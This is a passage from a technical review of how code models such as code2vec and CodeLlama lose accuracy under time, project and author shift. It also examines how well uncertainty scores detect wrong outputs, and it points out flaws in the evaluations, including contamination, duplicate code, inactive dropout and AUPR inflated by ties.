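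When the author changed, performance fell much less for code completion than for method naming. Completion used the simpler network, so Li and colleagues concluded that simple networks are more robust to shift. But the difference could also come from the tasks, because method names vary more between programmers than the brackets and keywords that completion also predicts. The experiment changed the task and the network together, so it can't separate these two explanations.

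### The 2024 test sets

Three years later, Li and colleagues built three test sets for each kind of shift and ordered them from mild to severe. For time shift, they trained on releases from June 2020 and tested on releases from December 2020, July 2021 and January 2022. They used files by the same authors throughout so a change of author would not add to the effect of time. For project shift, they trained on Hibernate, Presto, Spring and WildFly together and tested on Hadoop, Gradle and Elasticsearch. For author shift, they again selected the four people with the most commits and grouped the files by main contributor.

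They measured the size of each shift in two ways. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares how often each token occurs in two sets of code:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) × ln(P(t) ÷ Q(t))

P(t) and Q(t) are the shares of token t in the first and second sets. Suppose `list` falls from 40% of the tokens in the validation code to 10% in the shifted code, `shard` rises from 10% to 40%, and brackets make up the other half of both. The divergence is 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.4) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.1) = 0.42, and the brackets add nothing. The divergence is zero when all the shares match, even if the tokens come in a different order. It is infinite if a token occurs in the first set but not the second, so the result depends on how the tester treats names that only one project uses.

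The other measure is the cosine similarity between embeddings, the lists of numbers CodeLlama uses to represent code. It is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

The table gives both measures and the relative loss in F1 for the plain fine-tuned model:

| Shifted test set | KL divergence | Cosine similarity | Loss, completion | Loss, method names |
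|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time: December 2020 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Time: July 2021 | 0.26 | 0.94 | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| Time: January 2022 | 0.32 | 0.91 | 6.1% | 2.4% |
| Project: Hadoop | 1.54 | 0.87 | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| Project: Gradle | 1.85 | 0.79 | 3.8% | 9.3% |
| Project: Elasticsearch | 1.99 | 0.74 | 4.8% | 12.7% |
| Author: mild | 0.12 | 0.91 | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| Author: medium | 0.35 | 0.87 | 1.2% | 5.5% |
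| Author: severe | 0.66 | 0.81 | 3.1% | 12.6% |

Both measures rank the test sets in the same order as the losses within each kind of shift, but not across kinds. Completion lost more on the last time shift than on the Elasticsearch set, which has six times the KL divergence. That time shift and the mildest author shift both have a cosine similarity of 0.91, but completion lost 6.1% on the first and 1.0% on the second. So an engineer who measures a KL divergence of 0.3 between a customer's code and the training data can't use this table to estimate the loss without knowing what caused the difference.

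Li and colleagues also built a more severe test. They trained a model on BigCloneEval, a tool for evaluating software that finds copied code, and tested it on Ruoyiplus, a platform for back-office management systems. The KL divergence between the two was 3.44. F1 on Ruoyiplus was 55% for completion and 30% for method names, both lower than on any of the other nine test sets. But the model was also trained on fewer than a tenth as many functions as any of the others, so the shift may not account for all of the difference.

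### Old code in new releases

A new release of a large program contains much of the previous release's code. In 2021, Li and colleagues attributed the small losses over time partly to the fact that most Java files in a project stay unchanged. Suppose that 90% of the functions in a later release are old, and that the model gets 70% of the old functions right but only 50% of the new ones. Its accuracy on the whole release is 68%, so the measured loss is 2 points, although the model does 20 points worse on new code.

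The sizes of the 2024 sets suggest the same problem. The June 2020 releases supplied 487,407 functions for training and validation, and the December 2020 releases supplied 466,759 for the first test set. If that test set held only new functions, programmers would have written almost as many in six months as the projects had accumulated in all the years before.

A time split can also put training code back into the test set, and neither study describes removing such code. But a model that had memorised much of a test set should do better on it than on validation code, and this didn't happen in either study. In the 2021 study, the validation set and the three later test sets each contain exactly 2,538 files, so they may be the same files from successive releases. If so, the model wouldn't have trained on the unchanged files, but they would still make the shift smaller.

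Another weakness of the 2016 test set is that two of its projects, Spring and Hibernate, may have changed very little in the two and a half years between the training and test releases. Spring went from version 3.2.5 to 3.2.17, and Hibernate from 4.3.0 to 4.2.23. Numbers like these usually belong to maintenance releases, which fix bugs in an existing line of the program. Hibernate's test code even comes from an older line than its training code.

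Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Evaluation Methodologies on Code Summarization*, dated individual methods instead of releases. They took snapshots of 160 Java projects at the start of 2019, 2020 and 2021, and kept an unchanged method only in the earliest snapshot that contained it. They trained on methods from the first snapshot, validated on those that first appeared during 2019 and tested on those that first appeared during 2020. None of the 18 earlier code summarisation papers they reviewed split the data by time. Fifteen pooled the methods of all projects and divided them at random.

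They compared three ways of choosing the training data: at random from all projects, from other projects only, and by date. For each comparison, they trained both models on equal amounts of data and tested them on the same methods. The next table compares training on other projects with training on earlier code, which can include code from the test project. Code2vec is the network from the 2021 study, and code2seq is a related network that builds a name from parts of words.

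| Methods removed from the test | code2vec, other projects | code2vec, earlier code | code2seq, other projects | code2seq, earlier code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates of training examples | 13.0 | 53.9 | 28.8 | 40.6 |
| Also any with identical code | 12.4 | 46.8 | 28.2 | 37.0 |
| Also any very similar to a training example | 8.0 | 12.0 | 26.1 | 28.5 |

Earlier code from the same project seems to raise code2vec's F1 score by 41 points, but by only 4 once close matches between training and test methods are removed. Code2vec can only return names that occur in its training data, and 72.5% of the test methods shared a name with a training method. Removing the methods with identical code changes the scores much less, because only 19% of the test methods had the same code as a training method.

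Close matches also hid much of the time shift's effect on code2vec. Compared with a random split, splitting by date cut its F1 from 63.7 to 56.2, a relative loss of 12%. With the close matches removed, F1 fell from 23.0 to 12.5, a loss of 46%. Code2seq showed no such increase, losing 9% with the close matches and 6% without them. The 2021 finding that time shift lowers accuracy by less than 3% thus comes from a model that depends heavily on repeated names, tested on projects that repeat much of their code.

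### What else changes with the author or project

A 2024 study assigned each file to its main contributor. If one person wrote 60% of a file and another wrote 40%, the whole file went to the first, so each group contained code by people who belonged to other groups. In 2021, Li and colleagues divided the Elasticsearch files among four authors but did not say how they assigned files that several of them had edited. Mixed authorship would make the groups more alike and the measured shift smaller.

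Subject matter could have the opposite effect. Programmers on a large project tend to specialise, so one author's files may deal with search queries and another's with communication between servers. Their method names would then differ even if they wrote in the same style. One of the three test authors in 2021 caused almost no loss. Li and colleagues attributed this to similar writing habits, but the two programmers may equally well have worked on the same parts of Elasticsearch.

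In programming contests, many people solve the same problem, so the author can change while the problem stays the same. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *CodeS*, built test sets from contest programs in Java and Python, and trained models to recognise which problem a program solves. For author shift, they randomly chose some programmers for each problem and used their programs only for testing. A small neural network lost 0.1, 3.0 and 10.3 percentage points of accuracy on the three data sets. Its accuracy changed by at most 0.5 points on random splits, which involve no shift, so the two larger losses are probably real. Shi and colleagues (2026) tested pretrained models on the same sets and found that author shift barely affected them. This suggests that the losses of nearly 50% in 2021 were not mainly due to style, although recognising a contest problem is a very different task from naming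 a method.

Projects also differ in difficulty, even without any change in vocabulary. In the 2024 data, the average function is 7.8 lines in Gradle and 15.6 in Hadoop, compared with 11.8 in the training projects. A short function gives the model less evidence for a name, but it may also be easier to name because it does something simple, such as returning a value.

Elasticsearch appears in two of the 2021 experiments, which allows a rough check on how much of the accuracy loss comes from harder test files rather than the change of project. The Presto model named 47% of methods correctly on Presto but 20% on Elasticsearch. A model trained on one Elasticsearch author's files scored 45% on the files of one other author, but only 23% and 25% on those of two others, hardly better than the Presto model. Much of the loss between Presto and Elasticsearch may therefore come from methods that are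 hard to name even for a model trained on the same project. For completion, the Elasticsearch model scored 44% to 48% on the other authors' files, while the Presto model scored 40% on Elasticsearch. This suggests that changing the project lowers completion accuracy by about 4 to 8 points, less than the 10-point drop the Presto model showed between Presto and Elasticsearch. These estimates are rough because the training sets differed in size and the test files were not the same.

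Arakelyan, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Distributional Shifts in Large Language Models for Code Analysis*, controlled for difficulty by keeping the test functions the same and changing the examples the model learned from. They grouped JavaScript functions by organisation, project and folder, and removed any test group that also occurred in the training data. Then they adapted CodeT5, a language model for code, with up to 32 examples from either the same group as the test functions or a random group.

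With 32 examples from the same group as the test functions, generated descriptions of functions scored 17 to 18 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human-written description on a scale of 0 to 100. With examples from elsewhere, they scored 5 to 6. For writing functions from descriptions, the scores on a similar measure for code were 16 to 19 and 14 to 15. The test functions were equally hard in both conditions, so the examples must explain the gaps. But some of the gain in summarisation may come from the project's habits of wording rather than its code. A model given 32 comments that begin with "Returns the" can score higher on BLEU without describing what a new function does any more accurately.

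The losses were about the same for folders as for whole organisations. However, the underlying data set assigns whole projects to either training or testing, so the test folders also came from unfamiliar projects. The result therefore doesn't show that a new module in a familiar project is as difficult as a new company's code.

### Shifts made to order

A tester can also create a shift by choosing or rewriting programs, which gives more control over its size. Hu and colleagues held out programs with unusual tokens for one test set and programs whose syntax trees differed most from the rest for another. Their small network lost 23 to 36 points under token shift. Under syntax-tree shift, it lost 26 points on one data set, 11 on another and almost nothing on the third.

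This method may select hard programs along with unusual ones. A program that solves a contest problem in an unexpected way is likely to contain rare tokens, and it might be hard to recognise simply because the solution is unexpected. Li and colleagues (2024) also objected that syntax-tree shift is synthetic and unrealistic. *CodeS+* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an extension of the same benchmark, added test sets based on measures of complexity, such as the number of nodes in a program's control-flow graph (a map of the orders in which its steps can run). Varying complexity is useful, but it makes shift and difficulty even harder to separate. *SimSCOOD* (Hajipour, Yu and colleagues) also simulated shifts in several properties of code to study fine-tuned models.

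Rewriting the test programs avoids the selection problem. For several tasks, Shi and colleagues altered each test program without changing what it does, so every original has a shifted partner with the same correct answer. In one task, the model had to find the Python function that matched a description. They scored it by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the correct function is ranked first, ½ if it is second, and so on. Changing the tokens cut the score by 30 to 41 points out of 100, depending on the model, while changing the structure cut it by about 1 point. Because both versions of a program do the same thing, the drop must come from the change in form. But a real customer's code also does different things, and such pairs don't test that part of the shift.

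Library updates offer a realistic change with a known cause. When a new version of a library changes how programmers must call a function, a model may keep suggesting the old call with high confidence because it appears often in the training data. Shi and colleagues used CodeUpdateArena, a Python benchmark of 536 training tasks and 134 test tasks built around such changes. They checked whether the generated code was grammatical, ran and passed the tests, which makes the benchmark a better match for multi-line completion than for the single-token completion in the two main studies.

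### Code that the model has already seen

The networks in the 2021 study learned only from the code the researchers gave them, whereas CodeLlama had already learned from a huge amount of other code before Li and colleagues fine-tuned it. Meta released CodeLlama in August 2023, 19 months after the newest project release in the 2024 test sets, and all seven projects were public throughout those months.

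Public documents don't show whether CodeLlama was trained on those projects. *Code Llama* (2023) describes the data as publicly available code, without commits or other information about time. *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs* (2023) notes that CodeLlama's makers did not disclose which data sets they used. *Trained Without My Consent* (2024) notes the same lack of public data for Llama 2, the general language model that CodeLlama is built on. CodeLlama was probably trained on at least one of the seven projects, since they are popular and open source.

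CodeLlama scored about 1% or less before fine-tuning, more likely because it was not yet giving answers in the form the test required than because the code was new to it. A model trained on large amounts of Java should complete far more than 1% of missing tokens even in a Java project it has not seen, since many of them are brackets and keywords.

The 2024 study thus measures a shift away from the fine-tuning data, and the "new" projects may not have been new to the model. Earlier exposure could be one reason why its largest loss was 13%, compared with 58% in 2021. Other possible reasons are that CodeLlama is a far more capable model, that in the project experiment it was trained on four projects instead of one, and that partly correct names raise the F1 score. Arakelyan and colleagues couldn't rule out exposure either, because the training data of OpenAI's Codex is also undisclosed, but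 they still found a large gap between examples from the same project and those from elsewhere. Shift experiments can therefore still be useful when the model may have seen the test projects, though exposure probably makes the losses look smaller.

Contamination can distort measurements of uncertainty scores more than measurements of accuracy. Suppose a model has memorised half of the functions in a test set and completes them all correctly with 95% confidence. It completes half of the other functions correctly, always with confidence below 95%, and its confidence on them is unrelated to whether it is right. Of 100 completions, 50 are memorised and correct, 25 are new and correct, and 25 are wrong. A wrong completion always has lower confidence than a memorised one, and has lower confidence than a correct new one half of the time. The AUC for error detection is (25 × 50 + 25 × 25 × 0.5) ÷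 (25 × 75) = 83%. On the new code alone, the same score has an AUC of 50%, which is no better than chance.

### Choices for a new test

The company with the code editor needs a test set that matches how its model will be used. If it retrains the model on a customer's code every few months, a split by date fits best, with each function dated by its first appearance. If it sells the editor to new customers, it needs to test on whole projects that the model has never trained on. Nie and colleagues also describe a stricter split, where the test code is both newer than the training code and from different projects.

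Removing duplicates takes some judgement, because exact matching misses many of them. *The Stack* (2022), which describes a public collection of source code for training language models, warns that many earlier models had only exact copies removed from their training data. The collection's makers also looked for near-duplicates, and they removed about 40% of the permissively licensed files, according to *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (2024). Their threshold was a Jaccard similarity of 0.85. Jaccard similarity is the number of elements that two files share divided by the number that occur in either. If the elements are distinct tokens, a function with 20 of them and a copy with three renamed variables share 17 out of 23. Their similarity is 0.74, which is below the threshold, so the copy would not be counted as a duplicate.

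A lower threshold catches more copies but also removes functions that are similar because they do the same common task. Customers also copy code and write standard methods, so a test without repetition would be harder than actual use. The company can keep all the functions, label each as a copy, a near-copy or new, and calculate accuracy and AUC for each group. The overall result estimates what customers will experience, and the result on new code shows whether the score works when the model can't rely on memory.

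To tell whether a model does badly because of the shift or because the test project is hard, the company can train a second model on part of that project and test both models on the rest. If the original model gets 40% right and the second gets 42%, the project is simply hard. If the second gets 60%, most of the loss comes from the shift. Both models need the same amount of training data, as in the experiments of Nie and colleagues. A company that can't train the model it uses can make this comparison with a smaller one to get a rough idea of how hard the project is.

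Proving that code is unseen is easiest when the model's training data is public. *Trained Without My Consent* uses SantaCoder because it was trained on *The Stack*, which anyone can check for a given file. For a model with undisclosed data, the company can use code written after the last stage of training, including any fine-tuning by the provider. The releases in both main studies are too old for this with any current model. The search for near-copies is still necessary with recent code, because programmers paste old code into new files. Private code from a customer is another option, as long as the provider has not already collected it through the completion service and trained on it.

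## Checking whether the score finds wrong outputs

To test error detection, researchers run a model on code with known answers, mark each output right or wrong, and measure how often a wrong output has higher uncertainty than a right one. This measure, the AUC, doesn't depend directly on the share of wrong outputs, so it can stay the same after a shift even if accuracy drops.

An AUC of 85% is enough for a fairly useful filter. If the scores of right and wrong tokens follow bell curves of equal width, a code editor that hides 80% of the wrong tokens can still show about 73% of the right ones. At an AUC of 60% it can show only 31%, and at 50% it hides right and wrong tokens equally often.

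### The 2021 results on unshifted code

In 2021, Li and colleagues tested five uncertainty scores on both tasks. The table gives the AUC for error detection, in per cent. Every row uses validation code from the same source as the training code, so none of these results involve a shift.

| Task and source of the code | Softmax | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Dissector | Mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
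| Method names: all seven projects | 56.3 | 56.4 | 75.0 | 73.1 | 67.3 |
| Method names: Spring | 82.1 | 78.9 | 89.7 | 87.1 | 83.6 |
| Method names: Hibernate | 78.9 | 51.7 | 89.6 | 93.6 | 78.6 |
| Method names: Presto | 61.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| Method names: one Elasticsearch author | 87.1 | 86.9 | 84.7 | 83.3 | 74.3 |
| Completion: all seven projects | 84.1 | 84.0 | 50.2 | 61.4 | 67.4 |
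| Completion: Spring | 83.6 | 83.3 | 50.0 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Completion: Hibernate | 85.0 | 84.7 | 50.2 | 60.5 | 66.6 |
| Completion: Presto | 86.0 | 85.8 | 50.1 | 63.6 | 60.8 |
| Completion: one Elasticsearch author | 85.2 | 84.8 | 50.0 | 63.6 | 64.7 |

For method names, dropout and Dissector had the two highest AUCs in four of the five rows. On Hibernate they reached 89.6% and 93.6%, compared with 78.9% for softmax. Softmax led only on the code of the single Elasticsearch author. For code completion the order reversed, with softmax reaching 84% to 86% and dropout at chance.

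One of the two explanations Li and colleagues gave was that softmax scores depend on the model's accuracy, so they do badly when accuracy is low. The method-name results don't fit this well. The Spring model had the lowest accuracy of the five, 28%, yet softmax had an AUC of 82% on it. The Presto model was 47% accurate, but softmax had an AUC of only 61%. Overconfidence may explain the Presto result better. The softmax Brier score there was 50.5%, close to the model's error rate of 52.6%. The two would be this close if nearly every output had a confidence near 1, which would make it hard to rank correct outputs above wrong ones.

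The other explanation was that dropout and Dissector need a deep network. This is reasonable for Dissector, which could read only one inner layer of the completion network. For dropout, the study's own results suggest a different cause.

It is also unclear which of the two is better on method names. In the four rows where they lead, they differ by only 2 to 4 points, and the study gives no margins of error. When Campos and colleagues reran identical configurations on different machines, their AUCs changed by up to 2 points.

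### What the charts show for shifted code

The 2021 study reports its results on shifted code only as charts. These plot AUC and Brier score as the code gets newer and as the author changes, and AUC against a confidence threshold for new projects. According to Li and colleagues, all five scores got worse to some degree as the model's accuracy fell. Dropout and Dissector did best on method names, and softmax and temperature scaling did best on completion, so the order stayed much the same as on unshifted code.

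The charts for time shift show a weak test of the scores, because that shift lowered accuracy by less than 3% and so gave the scores little chance to fail. Changing the project or author lowered the method-name model's accuracy much more, and a table of AUCs for those test sets would have been the most useful result in the study.

Li and colleagues also treat having fewer outputs above a given confidence on a new project as a sign of robustness. Lower confidence is appropriate when accuracy has fallen, but it doesn't show that the score separates correct outputs from wrong ones. For example, a score that gave every output zero confidence would do best on this measure.

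### Did dropout do anything in the completion network?

The completion network had no dropout layer, and its dropout confidences all fell in a very small range around 1. Suppose they were all exactly 1. Three results would follow:

- The AUC would be 50%, because every pair of a right and a wrong output would be a tie, and a tie counts as half.
- The Brier score would equal the error rate, because the squared error would be 0 for each right output and 1 for each wrong one.
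- The AUPR would be (1 + accuracy) ÷ 2, if the software draws the curve with straight lines.

AUPR is the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of selected outputs that are right) against recall (the share of all right outputs that the threshold selects). With a constant score, a threshold selects either everything or nothing. Selecting everything gives a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the model's accuracy. Selecting nothing gives a recall of 0 and an undefined precision, which many programs set to 100%. If a straight line joins these two points, the AUPR is halfway between 100% and the accuracy.

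Li and colleagues did not make this comparison, but their published accuracies are enough to do it. On the first validation set the accuracy was 45.45%, so a constant score should have a Brier score of 54.6% and an AUPR of 72.7%. The study reports 54.3% and 72.8% for dropout. The other four sets give much the same picture:

| Completion, validation set | Accuracy | Brier score if constant | Brier score reported | AUPR if constant | AUPR reported |
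|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven projects | 45.5% | 54.6% | 54.3% | 72.7% | 72.8% |
| Spring | 48.4% | 51.7% | 51.9% | 74.2% | 74.1% |
| Hibernate | 50.8% | 49.2% | 47.9% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Presto | 50.4% | 49.6% | 49.8% | 75.2% | 75.1% |
| One Elasticsearch author | 47.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 73.9% | 73.7% |

The largest gap is 1.3 points, for the Brier score on Hibernate. These gaps probably arise because the accuracy differed slightly between the two experiments. If the score is constant, the AUPR should equal 100% minus half the Brier score, a calculation that doesn't use the separately reported accuracy. For Hibernate that gives 100 − 47.92 ÷ 2 = 76.04, the same AUPR the study reports. The other four sets also match to two decimal places.

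The AUPR values of 73% to 76% mean that nearly all the confidence scores were tied. If the scores had been close to 1 but differed at random, the AUC would still have been about 50%, but the AUPR would have been close to the accuracy, at 45% to 51%.

The ties probably arose because dropout didn't switch off any units. The usual way to apply the method is to switch on a network's existing dropout layers, as *Improving Data Curation of Software Vulnerability Patches through Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes. This network had none, so every run would be identical, and a score based on the differences between runs would give every output a confidence of 1. The network's shallowness doesn't explain the ties, because switching off half of the units feeding its only fully connected layer should have changed the probabilities noticeably from run to run.

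Rounding is another possibility. The variance score divides by the number of candidate tokens, so its values are tiny, and a program that stored only a few decimal places could have rounded them all to zero. In either case, the AUC of 50% doesn't show whether dropout transfers from images to code completion. Dropout was probably never active in that test. The method-name network did have a dropout layer, and dropout was among the best scores there.

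### How ties inflate the AUPR

The AUPR values in the 2021 study are unreliable for other scores too. On code completion, dropout gave a constant score and its AUC was at chance, while Dissector's AUC was 61% to 64%. Dropout still had a higher AUPR than Dissector on all five validation sets.

The first row for method names is just as odd. At 30% accuracy, a constant score, which carries no information, would have an AUPR of 65.0%. That is higher than three of the five scores: plain softmax (49.4%), temperature scaling (49.4%) and Dissector (62.0%). Mutation had the highest AUPR in that row, 69.9%, but the third-highest AUC. Its label change rate takes few distinct values, so ties probably raised its AUPR. Li and colleagues attribute such disagreements between measures to the unequal numbers of right and wrong outputs.

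This is a widespread problem in research software. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, examined ten tools for calculating the AUPR, which they estimate researchers have used in more than 3,000 published studies. The tools gave six different values, from 0.416 to 0.684, for a classifier that only answered yes or no. Tools that drew straight lines between tied scores generally gave the highest values. Average precision is one method that avoids this. It connects the points with steps and correctly gives a constant score an AUPR equal to the accuracy. Scikit-learn, a common Python library for machine learning, supports both calculations, so researchers need to report which one they used.

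Anyone testing a score can catch this early by counting its distinct values. If 10,000 completions produce only three different confidences, the AUPR should be interpreted carefully and the filter can have only a few useful thresholds. Running a constant score through the same evaluation code also helps, because its AUC should be 50% and its AUPR should equal the share of positive cases.

The Brier score also needs to be compared with a baseline. In the first method-name row, the model's accuracy was 0.30, so giving every output a confidence of 0.30 would have produced a Brier score of 0.30 × 0.70 = 21%. All five methods did worse than this, including plain softmax, which had the lowest (best) score of the five at 28.0%.

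### The collapse of temperature scaling

Temperature scaling usually changes the ranking of outputs only a little. In seven of the ten rows of the 2021 table, its AUC is within 0.3 points of plain softmax's. In the other three, which are the method-name models for single projects, its AUC is lower by 3, 27 and 11 points. The largest drop is on Hibernate, from 78.9% to 51.7%.

Li and colleagues mention in a caption that the temperature-scaled confidences for these projects all lie in a very small range around 0. If they were exactly 0, the squared error would be 1 for each right output and 0 for each wrong one, so the Brier score would equal the accuracy. It almost does:

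| Method names, validation set | Accuracy | Brier score after temperature scaling | AUC of plain softmax | AUC after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 28.47% | 28.43% | 82.1% | 78.9% |
| Hibernate | 55.02% | 54.88% | 78.9% | 51.7% |
| Presto | 47.39% | 47.30% | 61.2% | 50.1% |

A very high temperature would do this, because the probabilities approach an even split over all candidates as T grows. For the logits 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1,000 gives the top candidate a probability of about 0.334, barely more than a third. With 10,000 candidate method names, every confidence would be about 0.0001. The later decimal places may still preserve the order of the outputs, as they mostly did for Spring, but rounding can erase it. On Presto, the AUPR of 73.7% is exactly what a constant score would get, so nearly all the confidences must have been tied.

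Rathnasuriya and Yang explain that recalibration with a strictly increasing function normally leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged, with exceptions for ties and numerical precision. Temperature scaling of the logits can lose a ranking in the same way.

A confidence near zero can't be a good fit for a model that is right 55% of the time. The temperature optimiser probably failed on these three models, for example by taking too large a step and not recovering. An error in the formula is less likely, because temperature scaling worked normally on the other two method-name models. For the Elasticsearch author, it cut the Brier score from 24.0% to 15.8% and left the AUC almost unchanged.

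The Brier score, where lower is better, would have hidden the failure on two of the three projects if used alone. On Spring it fell from 42.4% to 28.4% only because the model was wrong 72% of the time and its confidence was near zero on every output. On Presto it fell from 50.5% to 47.3%, although the uncertainty score no longer separated wrong outputs from correct ones.

Li and colleagues concluded that softmax-based scores are sometimes vulnerable to shift and depend heavily on the model's performance. The three collapsed results can't support that conclusion, because they come from unshifted code and probably from a failed fit. An engineer can detect a failed fit by printing the fitted temperature and checking that the model's average confidence on the validation set is close to its accuracy.

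### CodeLlama in 2024

The 2024 study repeated the test on CodeLlama, which has many layers, and added ensembles. Li and colleagues again show the error-detection results for shifted code only in charts. The axis for completion runs from 75% to 95%, which suggests that every score stayed well above chance there. They report the following pattern:

- AUC fell as the shift grew, for every method.
- Dissector had the highest AUC, on both tasks, and ensembles were also among the best.
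- Ensembles lost relatively little under severe shift.
- Dropout and temperature scaling did better than plain softmax overall.
- Mutation did worse than plain softmax in some cases, and its results varied more from one kind of shift to another.

The study reports "lower" Brier scores on the most shifted code as evidence of declining quality. A lower Brier score is better, so "lower" probably means "worse" here.

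Dissector did well even though its snapshots covered only the first third of the network. Li and colleagues take this as support for the idea that the model's confidence in a right answer grows steadily from layer to layer. The result fits that idea, but there may be a simpler explanation. Tokens that early layers can already predict are easy, such as a closing bracket, and the model usually gets easy tokens right. Dissector would then work as a measure of difficulty, whether or not confidence grows steadily.

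Mutation's weak result is less surprising, because a slightly altered model can still make the same ordinary mistake. A model can also be undecided between two names and still pick the right one, which produces a false alarm.

The dropout result passes a check that the 2021 result failed. If dropout had been inactive, averaging the dropout runs would have given the same predictions as a single run. But averaging raised CodeLlama's F1 from 71.9% to 73.5% on unshifted completion in the time-shift experiment. This isn't proof that dropout was active, since each figure is an average over five training runs, but F1 was higher with dropout on all the test sets for time, project and author shift.

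It is not entirely clear what the study counted as an error. Li and colleagues write about CodeLlama's mistakes, but they also let each method produce its own predictions by averaging several outputs. If they counted errors in those predictions, each method was tested on a slightly different set of mistakes, and part of an ensemble's advantage could come from making better predictions rather than from ranking them better.

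For method names, the marking also limits how high the AUC can go. A prediction of `getLineCount` counts as a mistake if the true name is `countLines`, although many programmers would accept it. Suppose a fifth of the counted mistakes are acceptable names like this one, with the same distribution of confidence as right answers. A score with an AUC of 90% on real mistakes would then have a measured AUC of 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%.

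### Which of the 2021 findings held up

Dissector still did well on method names when the model changed, and it no longer did poorly on completion. The improvement on completion fits the explanation that a network with one inner layer had given Dissector too little information.

Dropout also no longer failed on code completion. An inactive 2021 method would explain this, but much else changed between the studies, including the dropout rate, which fell from 0.5 to 0.1.

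The 2021 study also found that plain softmax was the best score for completion, but it was not the best on CodeLlama. The 2021 study以compared softmax with dropout, which gave a constant score, with Dissector, which had only one layer to read, and with mutation. Only the comparison with mutation was fair, and softmax won it by 17 to 25 points. Softmax may still have been a good score for the network in that study, since an AUC of 85% is respectable, but the study couldn't show that it was better than a working version of dropout or Dissector.

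Mutation was unimpressive at finding errors both times. It clearly beat softmax on two of the five method-name sets in 2021, but one of those was Presto, where the softmax scores seem to have been close to 1 for nearly every prediction.

Both studies also report that error detection gets worse as the shift grows. This may be the most important finding for the company with the code editor, because the filter weakens as the model makes more mistakes. Neither study gives the size of the drop.

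### Easy tokens can raise the AUC

A completion test contains many brackets and keywords, which a model gets right with high confidence. These can raise the AUC in the same way as memorised functions, even though hardly any programmer needs a filter for brackets. Suppose that half of 100 tokens are brackets, all of them right, and the rest are names, half of them right. The model is less confident about the names, and its confidence is no higher for the right names than for the wrong ones. The AUC is again 83% overall and 50% for the names alone.

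A change in the mix of tokens can also make a score appear less effective. If the new project has 40 brackets and 60 names, the AUC falls to 79%, although the model and the score are no worse on either kind of token. Some of the decline in the two main studies could come from such changes. Testers can check this by calculating a separate AUC for names, keywords and punctuation.

Campos and colleagues measured a similar effect on whole programs. They had two current models write several programs for each problem, then compared scores both across all programs and only between right and wrong programs for the same problem. When the predictors were tested on a new programming language, the AUC across all programs was 67% to 81%. Within a problem it was only 58% to 64%, for every method and both models, which suggests that the scores mostly identified hard problems.

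For Qwen3-Coder, a predictor that used the model's internal state after reading the problem, before it had written any code, reached an AUC of 89.1% on a familiar language. A predictor that used its state after reading the finished program reached 88.6%, so including the program did not improve the prediction. A score based on the problem alone can help a company decide which tasks need more testing, but it is little help in choosing between two candidate solutions.

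### Error detection with newer models

The same experiments test whether plain softmax confidence still finds errors. Campos and colleagues asked each model whether a program was correct and used the probability of its yes-or-no answer as its confidence, which is essentially the maximum softmax probability. This confidence separated right from wrong verdicts with an AUC of 64% for Qwen3-Coder and 54% for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Changing the programming language made almost no difference to either AUC, but gpt-oss-20b's was already close to chance. The kind of task mattered more for Qwen3-Coder, whose AUC was 67% on contest problems and 55% on practical tasks that call software libraries.

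Gpt-oss normally reasons before it answers, but in these tests it had to answer immediately. When it was allowed to reason on a sample of 498 programs, its "yes" probability predicted whether a program was correct with an AUC of 73%, up from 68% without reasoning. The reasoning used about 1,100 extra tokens per program.

Using a model's inner layers, as Dissector does, still helps on familiar code. Campos and colleagues trained a simple classifier on one layer of each model to predict whether a program was correct. For gpt-oss, the classifier's AUC was 86% on the programming language it was trained on, compared with 70% for plain confidence. On a new language, its AUC fell to 69%, level with plain confidence. The Qwen3-Coder classifier, trained on library tasks and tested on contest problems, had an AUC of 70%, compared with 82% for plain confidence.

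This result is less favourable than Dissector's in 2024, but the two methods learn different things. Dissector's snapshots learn to predict the token or name itself, while the classifier learns directly which internal patterns go with correct programs. Those patterns may be specific to one language or kind of task. None of these studies tested both methods on the same shifted code, so we don't know whether Dissector's approach is more robust.

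The choice of score also depends on the model and the task. Rathnasuriya and Yang found that none of their thirteen scores was consistently reliable across both of their classification tasks and all seven models, even without a deliberate shift, as their test code came from the same data sets as the training code. They advise testing each score separately for every model and task.

Wrong outputs are harder still to find when the outputs are longer. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested 17 scores on complete functions written by four models with seven to eight billion parameters, including CodeLlama. They checked whether each function was correct by running tests. On two benchmarks of short Python tasks, the best score for each model reached an AUC of only 60% to 70%, and which score was best varied from case to case. By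 comparison, the 2024 completion charts for CodeLlama start at 75%.

Scores designed for code may do better than scores borrowed from other fields. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) combines three signals: how uncertain the model was about individual tokens, whether its code matches a plain outline of the algorithm, and whether several versions of the program behave the same way when run. Across five models, the combined score had an average AUC of 77.6%, compared with 69.6% for the best score designed for ordinary language. Two of the three signals need a whole program, so they don't work in an editor that suggests one token at a time.

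## Checking whether the score notices that the code has shifted

Researchers can test shift detection without knowing the right answers, as long as they know which inputs are familiar and which are shifted. A company with a code editor could therefore run a detector on a new customer's code before anyone has checked the model's suggestions. But when the project, author or date changes, most scores detect the shift only slightly better than chance.

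### The 2021 results

In 2021, Li and colleagues compared their validation code with each shifted test set. The table shows the AUC (in per cent) for detecting shift on method names, and the relative loss of accuracy.

| Shifted test set | Loss of accuracy | Softmax | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Dissector | Mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time: 2016 | 0.3% | 49.0 | 49.0 | 51.0 | 49.8 | 50.5 |
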